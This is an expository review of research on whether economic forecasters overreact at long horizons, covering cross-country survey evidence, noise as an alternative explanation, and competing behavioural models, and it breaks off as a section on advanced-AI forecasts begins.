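Halperin and Mazlish used surveys from Consensus Economics to test whether economists revise their distant forecasts too much. The company collects predictions from banks, consultancies and other firms, and its surveys cover enough years to compare long-range forecasts with outcomes. In each survey, forecasters give a figure for the current year, one for each of the next five years, and an average for years six to ten.

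The surveys go back to 1989 for the G7 countries. They took place twice a year until 2014 and have been quarterly since. Halperin and Mazlish compared the forecasts of GDP growth, inflation, consumption growth and investment growth with World Bank figures. They left out outcomes from 2020 on because of the pandemic. Their data included the average forecast and the spread between forecasters, but no individual forecasts. About thirty of the 89 countries have at most 18 surveys, while the United States has 86, so countries with long records count for much more in the results.

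### Revisions and levels at each horizon

In the regression introduced earlier, a negative β₁ indicates over-revision and a negative β₂ indicates over-extremity. Each revision is the change in the forecast since the previous survey. In their text, Halperin and Mazlish define the forecast error as the forecast minus the outcome, but their formula uses the outcome minus the forecast. Only the formula is consistent with how they interpret the signs of the coefficients.

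| Years ahead | Revision (β₁) | Previous forecast (β₂) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 8,513 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 7,776 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 7,074 |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 6,400 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 5,735 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 5,067 |
| 6–10 | −0.21 | −0.44 | 3,221 |

Only the one-year revision coefficient is too small to distinguish from zero. When forecasters raise their six-to-ten-year forecast by one standard deviation, the new forecast tends to be 0.21 standard deviations too high. If the previous forecast was already one standard deviation above the country's usual level, the new one tends to be another 0.44 standard deviations too high.

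Both coefficients drift downward from the current year to year five, and then both more than double in the final row. Some of that jump may arise because the survey asks for a five-year average there, in which good and bad years partly cancel, making the typical error smaller. Suppose a typical upward revision leads to a shortfall of 0.2 percentage points at both horizons, and unforeseeable events move growth in any single year by about 2 points. The shortfall is then 0.10 of a typical error for a single year. If the years are independent, unforeseeable events move a five-year average by only about 0.9 points, so the same shortfall is 0.22 of a typical error. This does not affect the trend over the first six rows, because each covers a single year.

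### Splitting the sample

The pattern is similar for each of the four variables. At horizons of two years or more, the revision coefficient is always negative, and it is statistically significant except for GDP at two and three years and inflation at two. The coefficient on the previous forecast is negative for every variable at every horizon. The coefficients decline less steadily for single variables than in the table, but they are always most negative for the six-to-ten-year forecasts.

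Halperin and Mazlish also found the pattern in 23 advanced economies and 63 emerging ones, and in both the earlier and later halves of the data. Because the 2008 financial crisis made nearly every forecast from the years before it too high, they repeated the analysis without forecasts made before 2008 about 2008 or later. The results still held, though only 793 of the six-to-ten-year forecasts remained.

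These checks make it unlikely that one country or one crisis produced the result. But the outcomes of the six-to-ten-year forecasts fall between about 1995 and 2019, so even the countries with the longest records have only five separate five-year periods. Booms and recessions also tend to hit many countries at once. The margins of error allow for this overlap, but the 3,221 observations provide far less evidence than 3,221 independent ones would.

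### Whether the bias could have helped anyone at the time

A regression over the whole period uses information that forecasters didn't have. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that a bias counts against rational expectations only if someone could have used it to make better forecasts in real time. They draw a comparison with finance, where many variables that seemed to predict stock returns over a whole sample were useless to an investor who had only past data.

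Eva and Winkler's test first estimates the bias from at least 40 past periods, using only outcomes already known. It then corrects the next forecast for that bias, repeats this through the rest of the sample, and compares the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts. They applied it to the main American surveys of professional forecasters and households, and most of the biases in the literature failed the test. Correcting for them would often have made the forecasts worse, probably because the biases change over time. The two biases that passed were a lasting tendency to misjudge the average level of bond yields and a tendency for individual forecasts to be too widely scattered around their average.

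But these forecasts looked at most a year ahead, where the 89-country data show little overreaction either. Halperin and Mazlish applied the same kind of test to longer horizons, using the formula

corrected forecast = forecast + β₁ × revision + β₂ × previous forecast

with all quantities in standard deviations from their usual level. At six to ten years, with the coefficients from the table, a forecast that was one standard deviation high at the last survey and has since risen by another would come down by 0.65.

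The correction reduced the sum of squared errors by 2% for the current year, 11% at one year, 16% to 18% at two to five years, and 22% at six to ten. The 22% reduction makes the typical error about 12% smaller, which is modest for any single forecast but large for a formula that contains nothing specific to the country. At the longest horizon, the corrected forecasts stayed at least 20% ahead throughout the test period, so the gain doesn't depend on a few lucky years at the end.

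The 22% gain may not have been achievable in real time. Halperin and Mazlish write that the correction uses only information available at the time. For the longest forecasts, someone making a correction at the start of 2006 would know the full outcomes only of those made up to 1995. Halperin and Mazlish say they left out forecasts made later than the one being corrected, but they don't mention leaving out earlier ones whose outcomes were still unknown. If they kept those in, the real-time gain would probably have been smaller than 22%.

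### Short-term forecasts, booms and reversals

If long-term forecasts overreact most, one might expect changes in them to precede the biggest economic disappointments. Bordalo and colleagues found a similar pattern among American companies, where rising long-term earnings forecasts preceded investment booms and later busts. Halperin and Mazlish looked for this pattern across countries. They estimated how growth and investment behaved after one-year changes in GDP growth forecasts, controlling for the current-year forecast and the recent state of the economy. Short-term forecasts here cover the current year and the next two, and long-term forecasts cover years six to ten.

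| Forecast that rose | Outcome | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | GDP growth | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Short-term | Investment growth | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.31 |
| Long-term | GDP growth | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Long-term | Investment growth | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.05 |

After short-term forecasts rose, there was a boom and then a reversal, each about a third of a standard deviation in size. There was almost no boom or reversal after long-term forecasts rose. The short-term reversal depends heavily on the forecast changes of 2005 to 2007. Without them, the boom remains, but the reversal shrinks to −0.08 for GDP and −0.12 for investment, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

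Stock returns show a similar pattern. In 34 countries, high short-term growth forecasts preceded low returns over the following year, and long-term forecasts were weaker predictors. In the United States alone, however, long-term forecasts were better predictors of returns over three and five years.

This is consistent with the finding about overreaction, because a forecast can be badly wrong without anyone acting on it. Halperin and Mazlish suggest that the people who make business decisions may not share the forecasters' views of the distant future, or may share them but give them little weight when deciding what to build this year. The most overreactive forecasts are therefore not necessarily the most damaging to an economy.

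### How noise imitates overreaction

Random noise can make the error-revision coefficient negative even without overreaction. De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, show that if noise increases with the horizon, it can turn a positive coefficient negative at long horizons.

To see how, take forecasters who read all news correctly but whose published figure also contains a random slip, n, with a new slip each time. Then

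revision = news + nₜ − nₜ₋₁

error = surprise − nₜ

where the surprise is whatever happens after the forecast. Writing V for the variance of the news and N for the variance of the noise, the slope is

b = −N / (V + 2N)

The numerator is negative because today's slip enters the revision and the error with opposite signs. The denominator is the variance of the revision, which contains both today's slip and the previous one.

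Noise can also turn the slope from positive to negative for forecasters who underreact. If they move only 80% as far as the news warrants, the slope would be +0.25 without noise. With noise, it becomes (0.25V − N) / (V + 2N), where V is now the variance of their noise-free revisions.

| V | N | Slope if forecasters read news correctly | Slope if they underreact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
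| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

The first row could describe a forecast for this year, about which a lot of news arrives, and the second a noisier forecast for a distant year. The slope in the last column goes from positive to negative, as it does in the 89 countries, even though these forecasters underreact by the same proportion throughout.

The third row has no more noise than the first, but its slope is lower because there is less news. Distant forecasts also receive little news, since most of what happens this year should barely change the forecast for ten years ahead. A constant amount of noise can therefore produce a coefficient that falls with the horizon.

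### Noise in analysts' earnings forecasts

De Silva and Thesmar measured noise in the forecasts that stock analysts made between 1990 and 2020 of American companies' earnings per share one, two and three years ahead. In their method, a computer learns to predict earnings from company accounts and share prices over the previous five years. It also learns to predict the analysts' forecasts. The gap between the two predictions is the analysts' bias, because it shows how they misuse public information.

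This leaves the part of the analysts' forecasts that public data can't predict. To the extent that it moves with the part of earnings that public data can't predict, the analysts must know something extra, and the rest of it is noise.

The estimates below come from an earlier draft, *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021). All figures are percentages of the average squared earnings per share. The last three columns are averages over seven statistical methods and use earnings divided by the share price, so the columns do not add up exactly.

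| Years ahead | Analysts' squared error | Best statistical forecast's squared error | Bias | Noise | Information advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 25.1 | 12.6 | 8.7 | 5.6 |

Analysts' forecasts were more accurate than the computer's one year ahead but much less accurate at two and three years, when they were worse even than repeating the company's latest earnings. Bias and noise both grew severalfold with the horizon, and noise was large even though the study used the median forecast for each company, which should cancel much of it. Only a quarter as many companies have three-year forecasts as one-year forecasts, and those companies tend to be larger and older, but bias and noise also rose among companies with forecasts at all three horizons.

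The information advantage in the last column was roughly constant in the draft, but in the published version De Silva and Thesmar conclude that it decays rapidly as the horizon lengthens, while noise and bias still increase strongly. The newer conclusion is easier to believe, since talking to a company's managers should reveal more about next year than about the year after next. It also fits another result in the draft, that adding the analysts' forecasts to the statistical ones reduced the squared error by 38% one year ahead but by only 3% three years ahead.

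Some of this noise may be overreaction. The method assumes that analysts give their private information the right weight. If they give it too much, their forecasts vary more than the information justifies, and the method counts the excess variation as noise. De Silva and Thesmar relaxed this assumption in an appendix, but they had to make some strong assumptions about how noise depends on the number of analysts. Analysts then appeared to weight private information about correctly at short horizons and too heavily at long ones. Noise still rose with the horizon, though less steeply.

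The same ambiguity affects Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of earnings and investment forecasts. They used forecasts from 2007 to 2025 and included only analysts who had predicted both quantities for a company on the same date, so differences between analysts can't explain why the one-year earnings forecasts underreacted while the investment forecasts overreacted. They attribute the contrast to accountability. Investors check earnings forecasts quickly and analysts' careers depend on them, whereas few people check a forecast of capital expenditure. Few people check distant forecasts either, which would explain why the coefficient fell with the horizon for both quantities.

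But forecasts that nobody checks are likely to be careless, and carelessness produces noise as well as overreaction. Banerjee and colleagues found that analysts also disagreed more in settings with less scrutiny, including longer horizons. Their results still show that the horizon isn't the only thing that matters, because the coefficient had different signs for two quantities that were both forecast one year ahead. In the investment forecasts, they also didn't find the stronger overreaction for less persistent series that appeared in the experiments.

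### How much noise could explain in the 89 countries

Halperin and Mazlish respond to the noise objection by looking at how much forecasters disagree. If distant forecasts were noisier, forecasters should disagree more about them. In the 89-country data, disagreement typically rises a little between the current year and the next and then tends to fall. The average squared error is also no larger at six to ten years than for the current year. Disagreement does rise with the horizon among analysts forecasting a single company's earnings, but economists forecasting GDP may differ from them.

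Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, followed disagreement month by month in the American part of the same survey from 1991 to 2008. They recorded the standard deviation across an average of 26 forecasters as the target year approached:

| Months before the end of the target year | GDP growth (percentage points) | Inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
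| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

For GDP growth, nearly all the increase in disagreement comes within the first year. This supports the reply for horizons beyond two years. It supports the reply less well for the change from underreaction to overreaction, which happens between the current year and year two, where disagreement is still rising.

The reply also falls short because showing that noise is constant isn't enough. The effect of noise on the slope depends on how large it is relative to news. Suppose 26 forecasters differ by 0.4 points, and all of that difference is noise that is new in each survey. Their average then contains noise of about 0.08 points. If the average forecast for this year typically moves by a full point between surveys, that noise lowers the slope by less than 0.01. If the average ten-year forecast typically moves by only 0.2 points,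 the same noise lowers the slope by about 0.15, which would account for most of the −0.21 slope in the data.

This example probably exaggerates the effect of noise, because much of the disagreement between forecasters persists from year to year. Patton and Timmermann sorted forecasters into thirds each year. At short horizons, a forecaster in the most optimistic third on GDP growth had a 63% chance of being there again the following year, compared with 33% if positions were random. At horizons of more than a year, the chance of staying in either the most optimistic or the most pessimistic third was always above 50%. They conclude that forecasters disagree mainly because they hold different prior beliefs or use different models. If a forecaster is always half a point too high, that error cancels out of the revision, so this kind of disagreement does not bias the revision coefficient.

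Disagreement also doesn't measure noise that forecasters share, at any horizon. If a fashionable idea or a misleading article moves all their forecasts by the same amount, it adds noise without changing the spread between them. De Silva and Thesmar found signs of shared noise among analysts. They compared companies followed by few analysts with companies followed by many, and estimated how much noise would remain in the average forecast of infinitely many analysts. For one-year forecasts, noise would fall from 1.8% with a single analyst to 0.4%. For three-year forecasts, it would fall only from 6.5% to 3.2%, so about half of the noise at that horizon seems to be shared.

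A large increase in shared noise would show up in the squared errors, but a moderate one might not, because the six-to-ten-year figure is an average over several years, whose ups and downs partly cancel.

The coefficient on the previous forecast gives better evidence against noise as the whole explanation. Fresh noise, which is independent from one survey to the next, affects this coefficient much less than the one on the revision, because a slip in the last survey has no bearing on the error in this one. If noise and news each have a variance of 0.25, as in the second row of the earlier table, and the underlying rational forecasts have a variance of 1, a regression on both variables gives a coefficient of −0.36 on the revision and −0.07 on the previous forecast. With fresh noise, the coefficient on the previous forecast is always closer to zero than the one on the revision, even after standardising.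 In the actual forecasts for six to ten years, it is about twice as large in absolute value, at −0.44 against −0.21.

To produce that, noise would have to be shared by most forecasters and last for several surveys. For example, economists might become too hopeful about a country for no good reason and remain so for years. This is hard to tell apart from overreaction, which would make them too hopeful because the country had recently done well. Neither coefficient tests whether recent news caused the optimism, since the regression doesn't include that news. The experiments do test this, because the researchers know which values came before each forecast.

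So noise may well account for part of the fall in the revision coefficient, possibly a large part. It is a less convincing explanation of why unusually high distant forecasts turn out too high. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimate that noise accounts for 10–30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error, about as much as bias does. Noise and bias may have a common source. In Sung (2024), *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, limits on attention and memory make short-term forecasts adjust slowly, while long-term forecasts may overreact.

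### Pulling distant forecasts toward the average

For someone who only wants to use a forecast, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Suppose the ten-year forecast for a country's growth is usually 2% and is now 3%. If the forecasters have moved twice as far from 2% as they should have, the best estimate is 2.5%.

Now suppose that they read the news correctly, but their forecasts contain noise. Let S be the variance of the rational forecast around its usual level m, and N the variance of the noise. The best estimate given the published forecast F is

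m + [S / (S + N)] × (F − m)

If noise causes half the variation in these forecasts, S equals N and the answer is again 2.5%. An unusually high forecast probably contains a positive error, so a reader should expect the true value to be closer to normal.

This adjustment should grow with the horizon under either account. With noise, this is because rational forecasts for distant years stay close to the long-run mean when shocks fade, so S shrinks. If N is 0.1, a reader should keep 91% of the gap when S is 1, but only half when S is 0.1. With overreaction, it is because forecasters exaggerate distant changes by a larger factor.

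De Silva and Thesmar used a computer to combine analysts' earnings forecasts with public data. The best combination had a squared error 13% lower than the analysts' own at one year, 34% lower at two years and 43% lower at three. Much of that improvement came from giving the analysts' forecasts less weight. Similarly, Eva and Winkler found that individual forecasters' predictions were too scattered, so pulling each one toward the group's average would have made them more accurate, even at short horizons.

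The two accounts do differ on how much collecting more opinions helps. Asking more people reduces noise personal to each forecaster, but it doesn't reduce a reaction they all share or shared noise, so a large survey still needs the correction.

The correction also needs a reliable estimate of what is normal for each country. Halperin and Mazlish based this on the country's earlier forecasts and left out any forecast with fewer than five before it. If a country's normal growth has changed, pulling its forecast toward the old average makes the forecast worse. The gains Halperin and Mazlish report are averages across many countries, where the old average mostly remained a good guide.

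## Competing explanations of why the error grows with the horizon

Several mistakes could make forecasters overreact, and each implies a different pattern across horizons. To compare them, suppose a series with a persistence of 0.8 rises from its long-run mean to one point above it. The rational forecast rises by 0.80 points for next year, 0.33 for year five and 0.11 for year ten, and any movement beyond that is the excess response.

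### Exaggerating the news

In 2018 Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a model called diagnostic expectations. It builds on a tendency that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named representativeness. People who learn that someone is Irish tend to overestimate the chance that the person has red hair, because red hair is more common among the Irish than elsewhere, even though most Irish people don't have it. In the same way, forecasters give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely:

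Fₜxₜ₊ₕ = Eₜxₜ₊ₕ + θ(Eₜxₜ₊ₕ − Eₜ₋₁xₜ₊ₕ)

Here F is the actual forecast, E is the rational one and θ is the degree of exaggeration. A one-point surprise changes the rational forecast by ρʰ, so the excess response is θρʰ. If θ is 0.5, roughly what Bordalo and colleagues estimated for professional forecasters, the excess is 0.40 points for next year, 0.16 for year five and 0.05 for year ten.

The forecast moves 1.5 times as far as it should whatever the horizon, but the excess movement shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The error-revision coefficient is about −0.31 at every horizon. If it is standardised as Halperin and Mazlish standardise theirs, it shrinks from about −0.36 at one year to −0.03 at ten, because revisions to distant forecasts become tiny compared with the errors. The coefficients for the 89 countries instead become more negative at longer horizons.

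Diagnostic expectations also fail when a series has no persistence. News about such a series should not change the forecast, so there is no response to exaggerate. Yet participants in the first experiment moved their forecasts by 0.45 points for each point in the latest value. Older models instead predict too strong a response. In adaptive expectations, which economists have used since the 1950s, a forecaster moves a fixed share of the way from the previous forecast to the latest value. Afrouzi and colleagues estimated that share at 0.83 across all their series, which is far too high for the least persistent ones.

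### Overestimating persistence

Forecasters may instead overestimate how long shocks last. The excess response then rises with the horizon before fading, as in the first growth example. If persistence is 0.6 and they think it is 0.8, the excess response is 0.20 points for next year, peaks at about 0.30 in year three, and falls to 0.25 in year five and 0.10 in year ten.

Such a belief could come from limited attention. In a model by Xavier Gabaix, which Afrouzi and colleagues discuss, people save effort by moving their estimate of persistence toward a default value. If the default is 1 and they give it the same weight as the truth, they would treat a persistence of 0.6 as 0.8 and a persistence of 0 as 0.5. This rule comes within 0.07 of participants' implied persistence for all six series in the first experiment.

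Overestimated persistence explains forecasts of the next value well, but the ten-period experiment showed that no single mistaken estimate of persistence fits both those forecasts and distant ones.

Financial markets provide evidence both for and against overestimated persistence. It would explain why investors expect too high an equity premium in bad times, and *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations* (Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus, 2023) describes the error that way. But if investors used the same mistaken estimate of persistence for short and long contracts, the prices would be consistent with each other, and Giglio and Kelly's variance ratio would be 1 at every maturity. For two-year variance swaps, it was 2.15. Diagnostic expectations would also give a ratio of 1, because they exaggerate every contract's response by the same factor.

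Overestimating persistence cannot by itself make forecasters underreact, but if they also miss some of the news, they can underreact at short horizons and overreact at long ones. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that expectations underreact at first to the main shocks behind the business cycle and overshoot later. They concluded that the evidence favours a combination of over-extrapolation and noisy information that is spread unevenly among forecasters. Suppose the average forecast registers only 60% of a one-point rise, and forecasters again treat a persistence of 0.6 as 0.8. The forecast response is then 0.12 points too low for next year, 0.12 points too high for year five and 0.06 points too high for year ten.

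This reproduces the change from underreaction to overreaction in the 89 countries. Halperin and Mazlish nevertheless reject models of this type because overreaction in them fades at long horizons, while in their data it is strongest at six to ten years. That argument is weaker than it looks. Part of the jump at six to ten years may come from the survey's use of a five-year average. The excess can also peak late in such a model. If forecasters treat a persistence of 0.8 as 0.9, it peaks after about six years, so a rise up to year five would not contradict the model. However, growth rates usually return to normal faster than a persistence of 0.8 implies, which would make the peak earlier.

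Overestimated persistence predicts that overreaction fades with the horizon only if the error-revision coefficient is standardised. If forecasters treat a persistence of 0.6 as 0.8 and miss no news, the ordinary coefficient is −0.19 at one year, −0.58 at five and −0.72 at ten. The standardised coefficient is −0.15 at one and five years and −0.06 at ten.

### Judging the long-run mean by the latest value

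Afrouzi and colleagues built a model around the long-run mean. The forecaster knows the persistence of the series but not its mean, and starts by guessing that the mean equals the latest value. Thinking about older values can improve this guess but takes effort. In the experiments, the older values were still on the chart, so forgetting them does not explain the error. Psychologists have found that people can actively use only a few items of information at a time, and that the most recent item gets attention automatically.

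If the true mean is zero, the forecast is

Fₜxₜ₊ₕ = ρʰxₜ + (1 − ρʰ) × min{1, [ωτ / (1 − ρʰ)²]^(1/(1+γ))} × xₜ + noise

The first term is the rational forecast and the second is the excess response. In it, ω is the cost of using older information, τ is the forecaster's confidence in the initial guess, and γ determines how steeply the cost rises as the forecaster uses more. Afrouzi and colleagues set γ to 2. If ωτ is 0.09, the model matches the response of 0.45 to a series with no persistence. For a persistence of 0.8, it then gives:

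| Periods ahead | Weight of the mean in the forecast | Share of the estimated mean taken from the latest value | Excess response | Total response | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The excess response is the product of the two columns before it. The mean barely affects a forecast for the next period, so the forecaster ignores older values and relies entirely on the latest one. A distant forecast depends mostly on the mean, so considering older values is worth some effort, and the forecaster relies less on the latest one. But the growing importance of the mean outweighs this extra effort, so the excess still rises with the horizon, approaching 0.45.

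The excess depends on persistence and horizon only through ρʰ, the share of a shock that should remain at the target date. Forecasting five periods ahead with a persistence of 0.8 therefore produces the same excess as forecasting one period ahead with a persistence of 0.33. The same mechanism explains why overreaction is stronger for distant outcomes and for series that soon return to normal.

The result depends on γ, which sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. If γ were 1, the excess would be the same at every horizon once the forecaster had begun to use older values. If it were below 1, the excess would shrink as the horizon lengthened, because forecasters would put so much more effort into distant forecasts. Afrouzi and colleagues set γ to 2 to avoid adding a free parameter, but when they estimated it from the data, the best-fitting value was about 10. The experiments therefore support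 the assumption, though nobody has measured the cost of effort directly.

The long-run mean model fits the distant forecasts much better than its rivals do. Afrouzi and colleagues fitted each model to participants' forecasts of the next value, then used it to predict their longer-horizon forecasts. Ten periods ahead, the long-run mean model missed participants' implied persistence by at most about 0.02, while diagnostic expectations typically missed it by about 0.55. Constant-gain learning, a simple rule in which forecasters estimate the process statistically but give older values less and less weight, did fairly well, missing by about 0.15. Like the long-run mean model, it assumes that forecasters give recent values too much weight.

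The long-run mean model is less precise for forecasts of the next value. When the process has a persistence of 0.8, the model predicts that forecasts move one for one with the latest value, but participants' forecasts implied a persistence of 0.91.

A more serious problem is that people still overreact when they know the mean. The Osaka students did, and so did the participants who had read that the mean was zero. Perhaps people do not act on a mean they have only read about, or perhaps they also overestimate persistence, a possibility that Afrouzi and colleagues do not rule out.

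The effect is also unlikely to be as large among professionals. An economist who behaved like these participants would raise a ten-year growth forecast by almost half a point for every extra point of growth this year. Professionals presumably find older data easier to use, which in the model means a lower ω and less overreaction at long horizons. A smaller effect could still matter in markets. If investors based a fifth of their estimate of the mean on the latest value, and monthly persistence were 0.8, the price of a contract for month ten would move about 1.5 times as far as short-term prices imply, which happens to match the figure for two-year variance swaps.

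In an extension of the model, Afrouzi and colleagues assume that forecasters see only a noisy signal of the latest value. If the average forecast again reflects 60% of the change, the excess response is −0.20 points for next year, 0.10 for year five and 0.22 for year ten. Unlike in the version with overestimated persistence, underreaction gives way to overreaction that does not fade at longer horizons.

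### How much uncertainty the news removes

*Smooth Diagnostic Expectations* (Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo, 2024) revises the model in which people exaggerate news, so that they exaggerate less when the news leaves them less uncertain. In its example, someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a stranger has red hair and then learns the stranger's nationality. If the nationality raises the true probability to 60%, a person with a θ of 1 believes it is 77%, which is 17 points too high. If it raises the true probability to 95%, the person believes it is 99.8%, which is less than five points too high, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

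For a forecast with a normal, bell-shaped distribution, their definition implies that the forecaster exaggerates by

θR / [1 + θ(1 − R)]

instead of θ. Here R is the variance that remains after the news divided by the variance before it. This year's figure removes much of the uncertainty about next year but almost none about year ten. With a persistence of 0.8, R is 0.61 for next year, 0.96 for year five and nearly 1 for year ten. If θ is 0.5, forecasts move 1.26, 1.47 and 1.50 times as far as they should.

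In this model, the ratio grows with the horizon but can never exceed 1 + θ. The excess response still shrinks, from 0.20 points for next year to 0.15 for year five and 0.05 for year ten. In the experiments, the excess grew, and for some series the ratio was far above this limit. Like the older version, the model also fails for series with no persistence.

The model also predicts that forecasters will be overconfident. In the example, they would understate the variance of next year's outcome by 16% and that of year ten by almost nothing. Professional forecasters seem to show the opposite pattern. Halperin and Mazlish cite a 2024 finding by Del Negro that they are underconfident at shorter horizons and overconfident at horizons beyond a year. Bianchi and colleagues add noisy attention elsewhere in their paper, which might bring the model closer to this finding.

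### Weak and strong signals

A person who is unsure how informative a piece of news is may treat it as closer to typical news than it really is. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and a signal points to one of them. If the signal is right 55% of the time, belief in that outcome should rise from 50% to 55%. If it is right 90% of the time, belief should rise to 90%. Someone who places each signal's accuracy halfway between its true value and a typical 70% would end up at 62.5% and 80%, overreacting to the weak signal and underreacting to the strong one.

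In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. They attribute this to people's imprecise sense of how informative signals are. Bianchi and colleagues can produce the same pattern by combining their model with noisy attention. The noise makes people underreact to every signal, and exaggeration outweighs this underreaction only when the signal is weak.

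This year's growth is a strong signal of next year's growth but a very weak signal of growth in year ten. Suppose that when growth changes by one point, forecasters revise each forecast by an amount halfway between the correct response and a typical response of 0.5 points. With a persistence of 0.8, the excess response is −0.15 points for next year, 0.09 for year five and 0.20 for year ten. This is close to the pattern in the 89 countries, and the explanation needs no assumption about the long-run mean.

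Halperin and Mazlish call the connection promising, citing Augenblick and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Ba, Bohren and Imas, but leave it to future work. The evidence so far comes from signals of different strength, not from the same news at different horizons. The explanation is also flexible, because the size of the typical response is a free parameter. If it were 0.1 points instead of 0.5, forecasters would underreact even to news about year ten.

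### Forecasters who are right to revise

These explanations assume that most of the movement in a ten-year forecast is a mistake. The movement may be reasonable if the long-run mean changes or is unknown.

In the simplest version of the model that Crump and colleagues use, forecasters attribute part of each surprise to a moving trend and part to a temporary cycle. Suppose they assign 10% to the trend, 60% to the cycle and the rest to noise, and 80% of the cycle carries over from each year to the next. A one-point surprise then raises the forecast for h years ahead by 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8ʰ points, which is 0.58 for next year, 0.30 for year five and 0.16 for year ten. An economist who wrongly assumed a fixed mean would expect a rise of only 0.06 at ten years and conclude that the forecasters had overreacted.

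Crump and colleagues tested the model on individual professionals' forecasts of 16 American economic variables from 1998 to 2016. The shortest horizon was one quarter, and the longest was between six and eleven years. The forecasters who were most optimistic about the next quarter were often not the most optimistic about the long run. But ranking forecasters by optimism gave nearly the same order at every distant horizon, as expected if distant forecasts depend almost entirely on each forecaster's view of the trend.

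Professionals also revised their long-term forecasts frequently, using information about other variables. For example, news about unemployment or interest rates could change a long-term inflation forecast. An error-revision regression of one variable at a time omits these links, so Crump and colleagues urge caution in reading it as evidence of a particular bias. But they do not assume that forecasters are rational or have the right model of the economy. Their results show that professionals treat the trend as uncertain, but not whether professionals revise their estimates of it by the right amount.

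Rational forecasters can also look biased in hindsight because of bad luck. Suppose a forecaster's best guess of normal growth is 2%, with a standard deviation of one point, and yearly growth varies around normal with a standard deviation of two points and no persistence. After a year of 6% growth, the forecaster should raise the guess by a fifth of the surprise, to 2.8%. The whole revision is a mistake if normal growth is really 2%, and it is too small if normal growth is really 4%. The errors are unpredictable when averaged over everything the forecaster thought possible, but only one of these cases actually happens. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson showed in 2024 that a mistaken starting belief could explain the long run of errors in forecasts of American interest rates.

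This luck should partly cancel out in a large sample of countries, but it may not cancel fully in the 89-country data, which contain few independent periods. If normal growth happened to be steadier worldwide than forecasters had reason to expect, their revisions would look excessive in every country.

Someone learning about a fixed mean should respond less as evidence accumulates. After twenty years of data, the forecaster in the example should raise the guess by 4% of a surprise instead of 20%. Halperin and Mazlish found overreaction in both the earlier and later halves of their data, which counts against this kind of learning. Forecasters could still be learning about a trend that keeps moving, because old data then lose their value.

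Rational learning explains the experimental results poorly, since a simple statistical procedure did much better than participants with the same data. Participants might have suspected that the mean could shift, but the instructions described the process as stable.

### Which explanations survive

The table compares the explanations using the examples above. The rows for overestimated persistence use a true persistence of 0.6, and the other numerical rows use 0.8.

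| Explanation | Excess response 1, 5 and 10 years ahead | Stronger for less persistent series? | Underreaction at short horizons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic expectations | 0.40, 0.16, 0.05 | Barely | No |
| Smooth diagnostic expectations | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | Yes as a ratio, but absent at zero persistence | Only with noisy attention |
| Overestimated persistence | 0.20, 0.25, 0.10 | Yes, if the default is near 1 | No |
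| Overestimated persistence and missed news | −0.12, 0.12, 0.06 | Yes, if the default is near 1 | Yes |
| Long-run mean judged by the latest value | 0.20, 0.39, 0.43 | Yes | No |
| Long-run mean judged by the latest value, and missed news | −0.20, 0.10, 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| Treating all signals as typical | −0.15, 0.09, 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Rational learning about a trend | None on average | No | In consensus forecasts only |

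Neither form of diagnostic expectations can explain by itself why the error grows with the horizon. Overestimating persistence probably contributes, since people overreact even when they know the mean, but it cannot explain how large the responses are at the longest horizons in the experiments. Rational learning could explain some of the overreaction in surveys, but hardly any of it in the laboratory.

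Two explanations can match all three patterns. Forecasters may judge the long-run mean by the latest value while missing some of the news, or they may treat all signals as typical. The first explanation has stronger support, because Afrouzi and colleagues tested it on distant forecasts that they had not used to fit it. News that is strong evidence about a distant year but weak evidence about next year could help separate them. For example, if a government passes a law that will certainly raise the retirement age in eight years, forecasters who treat all signals as typical should underreact in their ten-year forecasts of the workforce. If overreaction depended only on the horizon, forecasters would overreact to this news too.

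## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved, 2016 to 2026

Halperin and Mazlish could compare economic forecasts with thousands of outcomes. Forecasts of advanced AI mostly concern a single event that has not happened, so nobody can check them that way yet. But forecasters have been revising their dates for a decade, and those revisions can show signs of overreaction or underreaction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

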